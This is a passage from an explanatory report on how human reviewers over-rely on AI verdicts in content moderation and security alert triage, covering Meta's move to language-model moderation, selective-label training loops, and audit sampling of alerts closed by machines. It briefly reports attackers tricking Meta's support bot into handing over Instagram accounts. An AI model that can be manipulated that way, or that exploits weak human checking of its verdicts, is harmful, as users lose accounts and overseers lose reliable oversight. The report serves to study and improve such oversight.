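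Li and colleagues measured bias by adding a single phrase to one side's statement, such as an appeal to platform rules or a threat to complain, and checking whether support shifted compared with the original dispute. This let them study bias without deciding who deserved to win. But the method assumes that the added phrase shouldn't matter, and a merchant's offer of a refund might be a good reason to take the merchant's side.

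When participants received no suggestions, five kinds of change moved support towards the merchant: appeals to rules, threats, offers of compensation, technical language and extra length. Participants considered a merchant's threat credible but saw a consumer's threat as an emotional outburst, so a consumer's threat could also help the merchant.

The suggestions weakened four of these effects. In disputes with an added threat, support for the consumer was 12.1 percentage points higher among people who saw suggestions. The effect of technical language was no longer statistically significant. Participants said the suggestions drew their attention back to the main points of the dispute.

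Appeals to rules became more persuasive, however. In those disputes, support for the merchant was 8.3 points higher with suggestions than without. Adding a web link with nothing behind it also moved support towards the merchant, which was a new effect. One participant trusted such citations more "given the verification by AI", although no AI had checked them. A moderator could similarly assume that a model has checked every claim in a report when it has only labelled the report.

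These results are tentative. Li and colleagues tested ten kinds of change in two groups of 25 people, so one or two of the effects could easily be due to chance. Meituan, which owns Dianping, helped fund the study, and some of its employees are co-authors.

### Working moderators

None of these experiments recruited professional content moderators. *Explainability and Hate Speech* (Calabrese, Neves and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments that did, conducted with researchers from Snap, the company behind Snapchat. The paper describes published research with real moderators as scarce. Moderators often ignored generic explanations, which did not change their speed. Structured explanations cut their decision time by 7.4%.

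That result is about speed, so it doesn't show how often working moderators follow a wrong label. They know the policy better than crowdworkers do, which should help them notice when a model has misapplied it. But they may also see the same model's labels for months and learn that checking rarely changes the answer. Figures from crowdworkers could therefore be too high or too low for moderators. A company's figures on its model's accuracy don't show what moderators do when the model is wrong, but a platform could find out by running the kind of trial Bono ran with security analysts.

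## Meta's transfer of content review to language models

In the experiments on labels, a person always made the final decision. Meta is now giving many content review decisions to language models, so a growing share of posts on Facebook and Instagram have no moderator who could rely too much on a label. For those posts, users depend on the model's accuracy, how well Meta has tested it, and the people who handle appeals.

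### The handover in 2026

In May 2025, Meta claimed that language models were beginning to outperform people in "select policy areas", as quoted in WBHM's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI*. In March 2026, Meta announced in *Boosting Your Support and Safety on Meta's Apps With AI* that it would deploy more advanced systems "over the next few years" and rely less on outside contractors. The systems would take on repetitive reviews of graphic content, as well as areas such as scams and drug sales, where offenders keep changing their tactics.

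In June, the Financial Times reported that language models had taken over about half of all requests for human review, and that Meta planned to raise that share above 90% for some types of content by the end of the year. It isn't clear how firm the first figure is, because accounts of its source differ. 凤凰网科技's *Meta被曝使用AI取代人工审核员 大模型已接管50%请求* (2026), a Chinese summary, attributes it to people with knowledge of the plan, while Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*, writes that it came from Meta.

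Hutchinson's headline also gives the figure as 90% of staff, when it is 90% of requests. The target covers only "specific content formats", according to The News International's *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026). If the models take the easy requests, the work would also shrink by a smaller percentage than the number of requests. Suppose 90 of every 100 requests take a minute each and the other ten take ten minutes each. Automating the 90 would save 90 of the 190 minutes, less than half the work.

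On 25 November, the Guardian published accounts from several unnamed Meta employees. Heer (2026), in *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push*, quotes the Guardian's description of "skeleton teams", some of which had lost half or two thirds of their staff. Bot Mutiny's *Meta Employees Tell Guardian of AI Moderation Concerns* (2026) reports that one employee tried several times to raise a problem with a moderation team and found that the whole team was gone. It also reports the employees as saying that the AI systems struggle with nuance, especially outside English, and frequently remove posts that should stay up.

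Meta replied that in its latest tests the new systems made 13% fewer mistakes than humans on average "when enforcing against violating content" and found 10% more actual violations. It called claims of politically motivated enforcement baseless and said users can appeal.

The Guardian also cited counts by Repro Uncensored, a group that monitors digital censorship, which documented 210 incidents of account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026, more than six times the 2025 rate. These counts are weak evidence about AI's role because nobody has established how many of the incidents involved an automated decision, and the group may have received more reports as it became better known. Meta said most of the takedowns in Brazil followed court orders or electoral rules.

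### What people still decide

Under Meta's plan, people write the policies, train and test the systems, and make the decisions with the highest stakes. Meta's two examples are reports to the police and final decisions on appeals against account closures. Leaving these to people fits the rule that automatic action should depend on how much harm a mistake would do, since a mistaken police report or a wrongly closed account can do lasting harm.

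The examples do not include appeals over a single post. Meta says that users can still make these appeals, but does not say that a person will decide them. Users may also find it harder to reach a person. The March announcement introduced an AI support assistant that explains why a post was removed and what the appeal options are. Hutchinson reports that hackers later tricked Meta's support bot into giving them access to Instagram accounts, in an attack that affected about 20,000 accounts. One employee told the Guardian that even people who know someone at Meta struggle to reach anyone who can help with a nuanced case.

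The staff accounts also conflict with Meta's description of who will do the remaining work. Meta said in March that it planned to strengthen its own specialised team. An employee told the Guardian that the cuts reached full-time staff who handle complex cases as well as lower-paid contractors, such as those in Kenya. *Meta's AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia*, by the campaign group APC, says that the 8,000 job cuts Meta announced in May included people on integrity teams. If these accounts are right, Meta is reserving the hardest cases for a shrinking team, and those cases will either wait longer or each get less attention.

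### How a model qualifies

Meta compares a model's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers and deploys the model only when it has "consistently" done better than current methods. Meta therefore seems to treat the experienced reviewers' decisions as correct and to require that the model match them more often than ordinary reviewers and older software do. After deployment, Meta tracks the model's accuracy and watches for unexpected changes.

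Comparing a model with experts is reasonable, but it measures agreement with the experts rather than correctness. According to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, the models learn from past decisions by human reviewers. A model can therefore learn the experts' mistakes and be scored as correct when it repeats them.

Suppose the experts misjudge 50 of 1,000 posts. A model repeats all 50 mistakes and misjudges 60 other posts. Ordinary reviewers repeat 20 of the experts' mistakes, get the other 30 of those posts right, and misjudge 70 posts that the experts got right.

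| | Disagreements with the experts | Actual mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 60 | 110 |
| Ordinary reviewers | 100 | 90 |

On the test, the model appears to make 40% fewer mistakes than the reviewers but actually makes 22% more. This example is extreme, and a model could also look worse than it is if it were right where the experts were wrong. The risk of overrating the model is greatest on posts where reviewers share a blind spot, such as a dialect few of them speak.

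Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) reports that the measured share of nudity and graphic violence rose on both platforms, as did bullying on Facebook. Meta attributed this largely to better reviewer training and new review workflows, which had changed how people labelled the samples. If a model were tested against such labels as reference answers, its score could differ before and after the change even if the model stayed the same.

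### What the accuracy figures measure

Meta has published several results for the new systems, with different comparisons.

| Result | Compared with | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| More than twice as much adult sexual solicitation caught, with a mistake rate over 60% lower | "Our review teams" | How many posts each side examined |
| 5,000 scam attempts a day stopped | No review team had caught them before | How many harmless messages it also stopped |
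| User reports of the most impersonated celebrities down by over 80% | Reports before the change | Whether impersonation fell as much as reports did |
| 13% fewer mistakes and 10% more violations found | "Humans" | Results by language and policy |

The adult solicitation result may partly reflect how many posts the model can examine. Suppose there are 100 violating posts, and reviewers have time to open half of them and recognise 80% of those, so they catch 40. A model that recognises the same 80% but examines every post catches 80, twice as many. Users would still benefit from the extra 40, but the result wouldn't show that the model judges a post better than a person does. The lower mistake rate is better evidence of that, provided the model and the reviewers judged similar posts. If the model also scanned many easy posts that reviewers never saw, its mistake rate could be lower for that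 reason alone.

The later averages are much lower than the early result, which came from a single policy area that Meta chose to publicise. If ten policy areas counted equally and solicitation improved by 60%, the other nine would need to improve by only about 8% on average for the overall improvement to be 13%, and some of them could have become worse.

Meta's statement also doesn't define a mistake. If a mistake means a wrong removal, Meta's earlier figures suggest how large the gain is. In the third quarter of 2025, Meta put the precision of its removals at more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram. Suppose human reviewers remove 1,000 posts, 900 of them correctly. A model that finds 10% more violations removes 990 correctly. If it also makes 13% fewer wrong removals, 87 instead of 100, precision rises to about 92%. If "13% fewer" instead refers to the share of removals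 that are wrong, precision rises to about 91%. Either way, about one removal in twelve would still be wrong. Meta's 90% covers all removals, not just those by people, so the precision of human reviewers could be different.

Mistakes can also increase for some users even when the average falls. Suppose people make mistakes at the same rate in every language. If the model makes 20% fewer mistakes than they do on four fifths of posts and 15% more on the remaining fifth, it makes 13% fewer overall. Meta's average and the employees' complaints about languages other than English could therefore both be accurate. Meta says the new systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, compared with about 80 languages before, but these figures don't show how often the systems make mistakes in each language.

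One employee said that mistakes can happen at a greater scale because automated systems work faster than people. A model with a 13% lower error rate than human reviewers makes as many mistakes in total if it reviews 15% more posts. Its mistakes may also come in clusters. A moderator who misunderstands a slang term affects only the posts they review, but a model that misunderstands the term may remove every post containing it within hours.

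It is unclear which model the averages describe. The Decoder's summary of the June report already includes the 13% and 10% figures, from tests "since March", so the "latest tests" that Meta cited in November either were the same tests or gave the same results. The Decoder also reports that Meta had been using Google's Gemini for moderation and had recently told staff to switch to its own Muse Spark, and results for one model may not apply to the other.

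The figures are promising but incomplete, and they come from the company that gains from the change. The Financial Times put the potential savings at billions of dollars a year, though Meta disputes that cost is the motive. To make the figures useful to outsiders, Meta would have to publish how it drew the sample, whether the people who set the right answers had seen the model's decisions, and the results for each language and policy.

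### The case for automation

Reviewing disturbing material harms people. Former moderators in Kenya, who took legal action after working on Meta's content for as little as $1.50 an hour, described severe mental health problems. Even critics of automation accept that it can spare people this harm. *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay* (York and McSherry, 2026), written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, calls this the primary benefit, though EFF also notes that the people hired to train AI models face similar material. A model only needs to be about as good as people to serve this purpose.

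Speed is the other clear advantage. Meta says it can now add review capacity in any language as needed. If that works, posts would no longer wait, as they did in Facebook's earlier queues, for the few reviewers who could read them.

Consistency is a more mixed benefit. Moderators disagree about hate speech, so a decision on a post can depend on who reviews it. A single model applies much the same reading of the policy to everyone, which is fairer if that reading is right. But a second review by the same model is unlikely to correct a misreading, so the user then needs a person or a different system to review the post.

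### What EU law requires

The Digital Services Act allows software alone to make the first decision about a post, but not the decision on a complaint. Article 20 gives users at least six months to complain, free of charge, when a platform removes their post, limits its visibility or suspends their account. Someone who reported a post can also complain if the platform leaves it up. Under Article 20(6), platforms must decide these complaints under the supervision of qualified staff, and not by automated means alone. In the EU, Meta therefore has to involve people in appeals over single posts as well as closed accounts.

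The rule guarantees that a person is involved, but not that they judge carefully. The person reviewing the complaint may know that a model has already found a violation, and could confirm its verdict after a few seconds. It is unclear how often this would happen. In an appeal against removal, the reviewer has to catch a false "violation" verdict, and Microsoft's trial did not establish how much the equivalent error, a false "malicious" verdict, misleads people. A platform could hide the model's reasons until the reviewer has formed a view, as long as the reviewer still sees the user's explanation.

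The Act also requires some of the figures that Meta's averages leave out. Article 15 requires platforms to publish indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation. Under Article 42, platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must report twice a year and break down the accuracy figures and the number of moderation staff by official language of the member states. Comparing successive reports could show whether the number of moderators working in Polish or Greek has fallen and whether accuracy in those languages has changed.

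These duties would not resolve the complaints about nuance everywhere. They don't require separate figures for Arabic, Hindi or Swahili, and a published error rate is only as reliable as the sample and reference answers used to calculate it. A count of successful complaints could not replace an audit sample, because many people never complain.

### Demands for outside checks

EFF wants a larger role for people than EU law requires. York and McSherry (2026), in *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay—Accountability Must Keep Pace*, argue that automation should help moderators rather than replace them, for instance by flagging posts and setting priorities while people interpret the context. They want human moderators to decide appeals promptly and companies to audit their systems for bias, especially for conflict zones and languages with little training data. They also oppose laws that would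 in effect force platforms to automate.

EFF cites documents leaked by the whistleblower Frances Haugen, which show that Meta's algorithms for detecting terrorist content wrongly deleted nonviolent Arabic content "77 percent of the time". This presumably means that 77% of the deletions were wrong, not that the software deleted 77% of all such posts. Those algorithms predate the current language models, so the figure is weak evidence of how often today's systems fail. But it shows how badly a system can perform in one language while a company reports progress overall. EFF also cites research that found inconsistent and inaccurate labels in datasets for Maghrebi Arabic and Kiswahili, partly because companies had hired few annotators who speak them. A test that treated such labels as correct could miss a system's poor performance in those languages.

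The case for audits is stronger than the case against replacing moderators. York and McSherry don't compare current models with people on the same posts. If a model were more accurate in every language, keeping a person on each decision would lead to more wrong removals and more exposure to disturbing material. Showing that a model is more accurate would require testing it and human moderators separately for each language and policy.

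The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, takes a more favourable view of the change. In *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, its four co-chairs (Aswad, Carozza and colleagues) in March welcomed the prospect of fewer wrongful removals, better explanations to users and improved moderation in neglected languages. They also warned that AI systems still handle sarcasm, humour and coded language poorly, and urged Meta to publish test results showing how the models perform across cultures and conflict zones.

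In October, the Oversight Board's *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026) opened a wider study that will lead to guidance for the whole industry. The Board asked the public how moderation by language models compares with older classifiers and human reviewers, when systems should pass a case to a person, and how outsiders could audit them. CyberWell (2026), a nonprofit that monitors online antisemitism, responded with examples of coded language. In one Instagram video, the text "6 million" appeared beside a juice box emoji, which some users use as code for Jews because "juice" and "Jews" sound alike. A model that treats the emoji as a drink would miss the reference to the Holocaust. Meta says its new systems adapt quickly to such codes, and a public test on new examples could check this claim.

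An earlier Oversight Board study, published in July, found that widely used language models were significantly less likely to criticise governments that restrict free expression. The study tested what the models write, not how they judge other people's posts, but its finding is a good reason to include political criticism in tests of moderation models.

The Board has had early, confidential access to Meta's system for the new study, so it can examine evidence that the public has not seen. However, it relies on Meta for funding, as Engadget's *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression* points out. Outsiders will be able to check Meta's accuracy claims only if the Board's report or Meta makes enough of that evidence public.

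## Learning from verdicts and auditing what nobody opened

Meta's moderation models learned from human reviewers' past decisions, and many systems that rank or close security alerts do the same. Reviewers judge only the items they open, so the software that orders the queue also determines what its next version can learn.

### Labels only for what reviewers open

The software scores each new alert, and analysts open the ones that score high enough. Their verdict on each opened alert becomes its label. The next version of the software trains on the labelled alerts, and its scores determine which alerts analysts open next. Low-scoring alerts never get a label in this loop.

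*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) named this difficulty. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D’Amour, 2025) explains it using a company that made small loans. The company had repayment records only for loans that loan officers had approved. If a proposed AI model would have refused one of those loans, D’Amour could check whether the borrower had defaulted, but there was no record to check when the model would have approved a loan that an officer had refused.

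A SOC has the same gap in its records. If a new ranking would replace 200 alerts that analysts opened under the old one with 200 that nobody opened, the analysts' verdicts show what the SOC would lose, but the added alerts could contain anywhere from 0 to 200 attacks.

A new kind of attack can stay among the unopened alerts indefinitely. Suppose a model scores each kind of alert by the share of reviewed alerts of that kind that were attacks. Analysts have opened 1,000 alerts about employees connecting an outside app to their email and found one attack, so the score is 0.1%. The SOC only has time for alerts that score above 0.2%. Attackers then start using such apps, and every day the SOC receives 50 harmless alerts of this kind and five real ones. About 9% of these alerts are now real, but analysts open none of them. After 30 days the SOC has missed 150 real alerts, and the score is still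 0.1% because the model has no new labels for this kind of alert.

Opening one of these alerts at random each day would correct the score. Analysts would find two attacks after about 22 days on average, which would raise the score to 3 in 1,022, or about 0.3%. They would then start opening all alerts of this kind. Lykouris and Weng reserve a place in the queue for little-known types of post for the same reason.

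If a model scores a harmless kind of alert too high, analysts open those alerts and label them as false alarms, and retraining on those labels lowers the score. The errors that remain after many rounds of retraining therefore tend to be scores that are too low.

Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, prove that retraining a model only on cases its own threshold selects for labeling can lead as far from the right model as its settings allow, even in a world that never changes. In their example, translated to alerts, every alert is an attack, but only a tenth of them get labeled. Retraining leads the model to rate the other nine tenths as harmless with the highest confidence it can give. The example is extreme because the model has a single adjustable number and has to treat the two groups as opposites.

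De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that standard statistical corrections for unrepresentative samples often fail here. These corrections typically give more weight to labelled cases that resemble the unlabelled ones, which can make up for kinds of alert that analysts rarely open, but not for kinds they never open. Valdrighi and colleagues instead train on the worst case within a plausible range for each unlabelled item. In their lending experiments, this worked nearly as well as training with every label, but the method requires someone to supply the range.

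Some evidence can also come from differences in how lenient decision-makers are, which Lakkaraju and colleagues use in a method called contraction. In a SOC, an analyst who reads further down the queue labels alerts that colleagues don't, but alerts below that analyst's stopping point still have no labels.

A team that only wants to know which of two rankings is better can split incoming alerts between them at random, so that each half contains about the same number of attacks. If analysts open the same number of alerts from each half and find 27 attacks in the first and 22 in the second, the first ranking missed about five fewer, apart from chance differences between the halves. D'Amour describes a more general proof of this idea by Ben-Michael and colleagues. The comparison can't show how many attacks each ranking missed in total.

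### Agreement stored as confirmation

Analysts' labels may not be independent of the machine. If an analyst accepts the machine's "benign" verdict, the system stores the same label as if the analyst had reached that conclusion independently.

Suppose reviewers open 500 phishing emails, of which a model flagged 400 and dismissed 100, and make mistakes at the same rates as the analysts in Microsoft's phishing trial.

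| | Verdict hidden | Verdict shown |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged attacks that reviewers label malicious, of 400 | 328 | 352 |
| Dismissed attacks that reviewers label malicious, of 100 | 83 | 54 |
| Model's recall, judged by these labels | 80% | 87% |

The model's true recall is 80% in both cases. Showing reviewers the verdict makes the model look better than it is. It also increases the number of dismissed attacks labelled harmless in the next version's training data from 17 to 46. The table leaves out harmless emails that reviewers call malicious, which would also distort the result.

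Errors of judgement are especially likely to end up as labels. In the experiment by Beck and colleagues, people let through 69% of the suggestions that broke a written rule. A platform that stored their answers would have recorded most of those suggestions as approved by a person.

Such labels can also hide over-reliance from anyone measuring it. Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026), in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, had 51 secondary-school students look for arthritis in 50 knee X-rays, with and without a deliberately imperfect classifier. The classifier had learned from labels in the same public collection as the X-rays. The classifier's help raised the students' accuracy from 60.4% to 65.3% when scored against the collection's labels. A radiologist and two trainee radiologists then graded the images without seeing those labels or the classifier's predictions. Accuracy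 scored against their grades rose only from 78.4% to 80.8%, which could be chance.

If the classifier and the labels share an error, a student is marked right for accepting it and wrong for noticing it. A SOC that judged its analysts by labels with such errors would likewise mark down those who correctly disagreed with the classifier. The study is only a warning, however, because the new grades were not clearly better than the old ones. The three readers agreed only modestly and found 23 of the 50 images too ambiguous to grade, which left 27 for the second comparison.

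### AACT and the alerts it closes

Ndichu and colleagues list several alert-queue management methods that researchers tested only in simulation. *Automated Alert Classification and Triage (AACT)* (Turcotte, Labrèche and Paquette, 2025) reports on a system that closed real alerts at Sophos, a security company that runs a SOC for many customers. Two of the paper's three authors work for Sophos.

For each new alert, AACT looks up how often analysts investigated alerts of the same category over the past day, week and month, both for that customer and for all customers. It does the same for the accounts and machines involved. It uses these rates and a few other facts, such as how recently the category last appeared, to estimate the probability that an analyst would investigate the alert, and closes the alert if that probability is below a threshold. Its counts are at most five minutes old, so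 if analysts have just started investigating a stolen account, further alerts about that account soon score higher.

Over six months, AACT processed about 3.1 million alerts and closed 61% of them, with a reported false negative rate of 1.36%. Sophos measures that rate by having people judge a random sample of the alerts AACT would otherwise have closed. The sample gives each category of alert equal weight so common categories don't dominate it.

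The sampled alerts also provide training labels. AACT's own closures don't count as labels, so the model doesn't train on its own past decisions. In one six-month dataset, this rule excluded 728,834 of 1,202,868 alerts. Analysts had investigated 34% of the remaining alerts, compared with 13% of the full set. Without the sample, the model would learn only from the part of the stream where threats are most common.

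The 1.36% false negative rate could mean two things. The term normally means the share of alerts needing investigation that the system closed. On that reading, if 13% of the 3.1 million alerts needed investigation, AACT wrongly closed about 5,500. But a sample of closed alerts directly measures the share of closures that were wrong. If the 1.36% is that share, AACT wrongly closed about 26,000. Turcotte and colleagues put the errors at under one per customer per week, which fits either reading if Sophos has thousands of customers. They don't report how many alerts people checked, or whether they adjusted for the equal weighting of categories.

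Most of the wrongly closed alerts did little damage, because the same incident usually set off another alert that AACT left open. Turcotte and colleagues know of two exceptions, both of which they trace to alerts that analysts had mislabelled.

AACT's labels come from what analysts did, so the system predicts whether an analyst would investigate an alert, not whether an attack took place. Customers often report analysts' mistakes and Sophos corrects the labels, but unnoticed mistakes stay in the data. Analysts see AACT's score, along with reasons such as how often colleagues investigated similar alerts. Turcotte and colleagues don't say that Sophos hides the score from the people who check the sample. If those reviewers see the score and miss 46% of the threats, as analysts in the phishing trial did when the agent's verdict was wrong, a measured error rate of 1.36% among closed alerts would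 mean a true rate of about 2.5%.

Turcotte and colleagues suggest giving a label more weight when several analysts have reached the same verdict. That would make the labels more reliable only if the analysts had not all seen the same score.

### REFINE and changing standards

An organisation's view of which alerts deserve attention also changes. An address that analysts escalated last month may be safe to ignore once the firewall blocks it. *REFINE* (Chen, Long and Wang, 2026) describes a triage agent designed to follow such changes at a large company's SOC. Chen and Long work for Baidu, a Chinese technology company.

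The agent follows a written triage guide that a language model produces from 100 past alerts and analysts' verdicts on them. The model tests the guide on small batches and revises it based on the errors. REFINE accepts a guide only if it catches every escalated alert among the 100, then chooses the most accurate of the guides that pass. If none passes, all alerts go to people.

Once the agent is running, people check a sample of the alerts it closes. A single missed threat or a clear drop in accuracy triggers a new round of learning. Each round starts from recent alerts and discards the old ones, so outdated standards don't stay in the guide.

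Chen and colleagues tested the guides on four kinds of later alerts, 150 of each, using the model DeepSeek-V3.2. The last column is calculated from their recall and accuracy figures.

| Kind of alert | Threats in the test | Share of threats caught | Share of false alarms closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | 66 | 100% | 34% |
| Suspicious program on a computer | 60 | 81% | 76% |
| Attempted theft of login credentials | 19 | 100% | 47% |
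| Contact with an attacker's server | 5 | 100% | 98% |

REFINE's guide caught every threat in the earlier alerts but missed nearly a fifth of the threats in later alerts about suspicious programs. Two other automatic methods caught only 49% and 58% of those later threats. With stolen credentials, REFINE erred on the side of caution. Most of the later false alarms came from programs that had not appeared in the 100 earlier alerts, and the agent escalated about half of them.

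REFINE takes its ground truth from analysts' daily decisions, which Chen and colleagues say reflect the company's own risk tolerance "rather than a universal ground truth". They treat disagreement between analysts as a difference in standards, not as error. This makes sense when the firewall has made an alert irrelevant. But if tired analysts start dismissing a kind of attack, REFINE will learn to dismiss it too, and the older verdicts that might have shown the mistake are no longer in the training data. The sampled checks can catch this only if the people doing them apply a stricter standard than analysts apply to the daily queue.

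Catching all five threats in the last row is also weak evidence, because an agent that misses 45% of such threats would still catch all five about one time in twenty.

### How many closed alerts to check

To audit closed alerts, a team picks a random sample and has analysts judge it without seeing the machine's score or verdict. Picking the most suspicious-looking alerts instead might find more attacks, but the team couldn't use that selection to estimate how many were left. Mixing the sampled alerts into the ordinary queue also helps, because people who know that nearly everything in front of them is harmless become reluctant to report an attack.

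Suppose a machine has closed 10,000 alerts, and auditors check 300 and find no attacks. If a share p of the closed alerts are attacks, the chance of finding none is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 1%, so the 95% upper bound is 1%, or about 100 missed attacks. For any sample with no attacks found, a quick approximation is

upper bound ≈ 3 ÷ number of alerts checked

The true number of missed attacks may be zero, but the audit can't rule out 100.

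This bound assumes that auditors recognise every attack. If they miss 17%, as the unaided analysts in Microsoft's trial did, the bound rises to about 1.2% (1% ÷ 0.83), or 120 attacks.

Auditors may do worse than that on the machine's own mistakes, even if they see no verdict. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 41,000 judgements from ten datasets on subjects such as skin cancer, deepfakes and online reviews. When the AI was wrong and one person had disagreed with it, a second person who had seen neither answer sided against the AI only 47% of the time. Cases that mislead a machine often mislead people too. If auditors caught only 47% of the attacks a machine had missed, finding none in 300 alerts would be compatible with about 210 missed attacks.

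Auditors need far larger samples when attacks are rare. In the SOC with 3,000 daily alerts, one in 600 of the unopened alerts is an attack. A sample of 300 would contain half an attack on average, and about 60% of such samples would contain none. To show that the attack rate among closed alerts is below the closing threshold calculated earlier, one in 2,000, auditors would have to check 6,000 alerts without finding an attack, or about 7,200 if they miss 17% of attacks. At $20 each, checking 7,200 alerts would cost roughly $145,000. A team that checked 40 a day would need six months, and by then both the attackers and the model would probably have changed.

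### Sampling more heavily near the threshold

A team can learn more from the same number of checks if it divides the closed alerts by score and samples some groups more heavily. Suppose the 10,000 closed alerts include 1,000 that scored just below the threshold, with 20 attacks among them, and 9,000 that scored much lower, with five.

| | 300 at random from all | 200 near the threshold, 100 from the rest |
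|---|---|---|
| Attacks in the sample, on average | 0.75 | 4.1 |
| Chance that the sample contains none | 47% | 1% |

To estimate the total number of missed attacks, the team has to weight its findings. Each attack found in the first group, near the threshold, counts as five because auditors checked one in five of those alerts, and each one found in the second group counts as 90. If auditors check 300 alerts and find four attacks, all near the threshold, the estimate is 20 missed attacks.

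The drawback is that the team learns less about the lowest-scoring alerts. With only 100 of the 9,000 checked and no attacks found, the upper bound on that group's attack rate is 3%, or about 270 attacks. A simple random sample would include about 270 alerts from the group and, if it also found no attacks, lower the bound to about 100. A new kind of attack can score anywhere below the threshold, including at the very bottom, so concentrating the whole audit near the threshold could miss it. Sampling from every category of alert, as Sophos does, gives some protection, unless new attacks fall into a large, familiar category.

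### Measuring reviewers separately from the ranking

Checking the unopened alerts measures how well the ranking works, but finding attacks that analysts opened and dismissed requires a second audit. In the SOC with 3,000 daily alerts, the two audits together would show that the ranking's recall is 90% and the analysts' recall is 85%. Without the second audit, the analysts would seem to catch every attack in the alerts they open.

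Recall can be low for some kinds of attack even when the error rate among closed alerts is low. In the test by Tsegai and colleagues, 99.3% of the alerts that AIDA dismissed were harmless, yet it dismissed four of the five attack alerts that did not come from web scanning.

A team also needs to know how often analysts agree with the machine when it is right and how often they agree when it is wrong. Suppose two analysts each judge 1,000 alerts, and the machine is wrong on 50 of them.

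| | Analyst A | Analyst B |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees when the machine is right | 920 of 950 | 940 of 950 |
| Agrees when the machine is wrong | 30 of 50 | 10 of 50 |
| Overall agreement | 95% | 95% |
| Override rate | 5% | 5% |
| Correct verdicts | 94% | 98% |

A manager who looked only at agreement or overrides would see no difference between them, although A accepted three times as many of the machine's errors. An override target wouldn't help, since an analyst could meet it by rejecting correct verdicts.

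Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, make a similar argument about research. They reviewed 22 studies that measured whether people relied on AI appropriately, and excluded studies that reported only accuracy, agreement or how often people switched to the AI's answer. Almost all of the 22 tested novices, so even the studies with better measures provide little evidence about professionals.

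If people answer before they see the AI's verdict, researchers can be more precise. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) uses two ratios:

relative AI reliance = switches to a correct AI ÷ cases where the person was first wrong and the AI right

relative self-reliance = correct answers kept ÷ cases where the person was first right and the AI wrong

In Berger and colleagues' data, the first was 34% and the second 80%. Participants ignored good advice much more often than they followed bad advice. But they had committed to an answer before seeing the advice, which may have made them more stubborn than an analyst who sees the verdict from the start.

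Reviewers would have made some of the same errors without the machine, so accepting a wrong verdict is not always over-reliance, though Raees and Papangelis define it that way. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) notes that some studies compare the joint result with what people achieve alone, and a SOC can make the same comparison for the machine's errors. In Microsoft's trial, 17% of analysts who saw no verdict missed the same kind of email, so the agent's output can explain at most 29 points of the 46% miss rate among those who saw one.

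Wrong verdicts are also scarce. A team needs about 100 of them to estimate the share that analysts accept within ten percentage points. If its agent wrongly dismisses one attack a day, collecting that many takes more than three months, even if someone independently identifies every one. A team that can't wait that long has to plant alerts whose answers it already knows.

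## Screens and working practices meant to reduce over-reliance

A team that knows how often its analysts accept wrong verdicts can try to lower that rate by changing what the analysts see, what they must do before deciding, or who checks their work. Few of these changes have been tested with working analysts. Ndichu and colleagues reviewed 119 publications on alert screening and concluded that algorithmic progress "has outpaced operational validation".

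### Judging before the verdict appears

A cognitive forcing function interrupts people as they decide, so that they think about the case instead of accepting the first answer. Software can hide its answer until the reviewer has given one, show it only on request, or make the reviewer wait for it. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested all three designs with 199 people on Mechanical Turk. Participants looked at photographs of meals, chose the ingredient highest in carbohydrates, and picked a replacement. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. The results below are for the choice of ingredient, not the replacement.

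| | No AI | AI shown at once | AI with forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing cut over-reliance by 16 percentage points, but people still did much worse on the meals the AI got wrong than people who had no AI. Total accuracy barely changed. The averages imply that forcing lowered accuracy on the meals the AI got right from about 72% to 67%, which cancelled most of the gain. On those rough figures, forcing would reduce total accuracy if the AI were wrong less than about one time in five. A SOC could still benefit if forcing prevented missed attacks and the errors it added were only needless escalations.

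The three designs did not differ significantly. People performed worst on the AI's errors with the designs they liked and trusted most, so a team that picks the screen its analysts prefer might choose badly. Forcing also gave more help to people who enjoy effortful thinking than to those who don't.

A 30-second wait on each of 1,200 daily alerts adds up to ten hours a day, although analysts could use the wait to read the alert. Having analysts answer before they see the agent's verdict may take less time. In Microsoft's phishing trial, analysts without verdicts took about 15 seconds longer per email than those with them. At that rate, 1,200 alerts would take five more hours, plus the time to reconsider when the verdict disagrees with the analyst's answer. Hiding the verdict also achieves little if the agent's verdicts determine the order of the queue, because analysts can guess the verdict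 from an alert's position.

The meal experiment provides little evidence of how well forcing would work in triage, and forcing doesn't work everywhere. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment in which 373 people made decisions about psychiatric patients' risk of violence, and none of the three forcing methods reduced the bias from AI recommendations.

### Explanations that make checking cheap

Explanations often fail to reduce over-reliance and sometimes increase it, because people take a fluent explanation as a sign that the machine is competent. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people weigh the effort of checking against what they gain from it. An explanation should therefore help only when it makes checking much easier than doing the task unaided.

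They tested this in five experiments with 731 people, who had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI was right 80% of the time. Its explanation was a highlighted path, which went through a wall whenever its answer was wrong.

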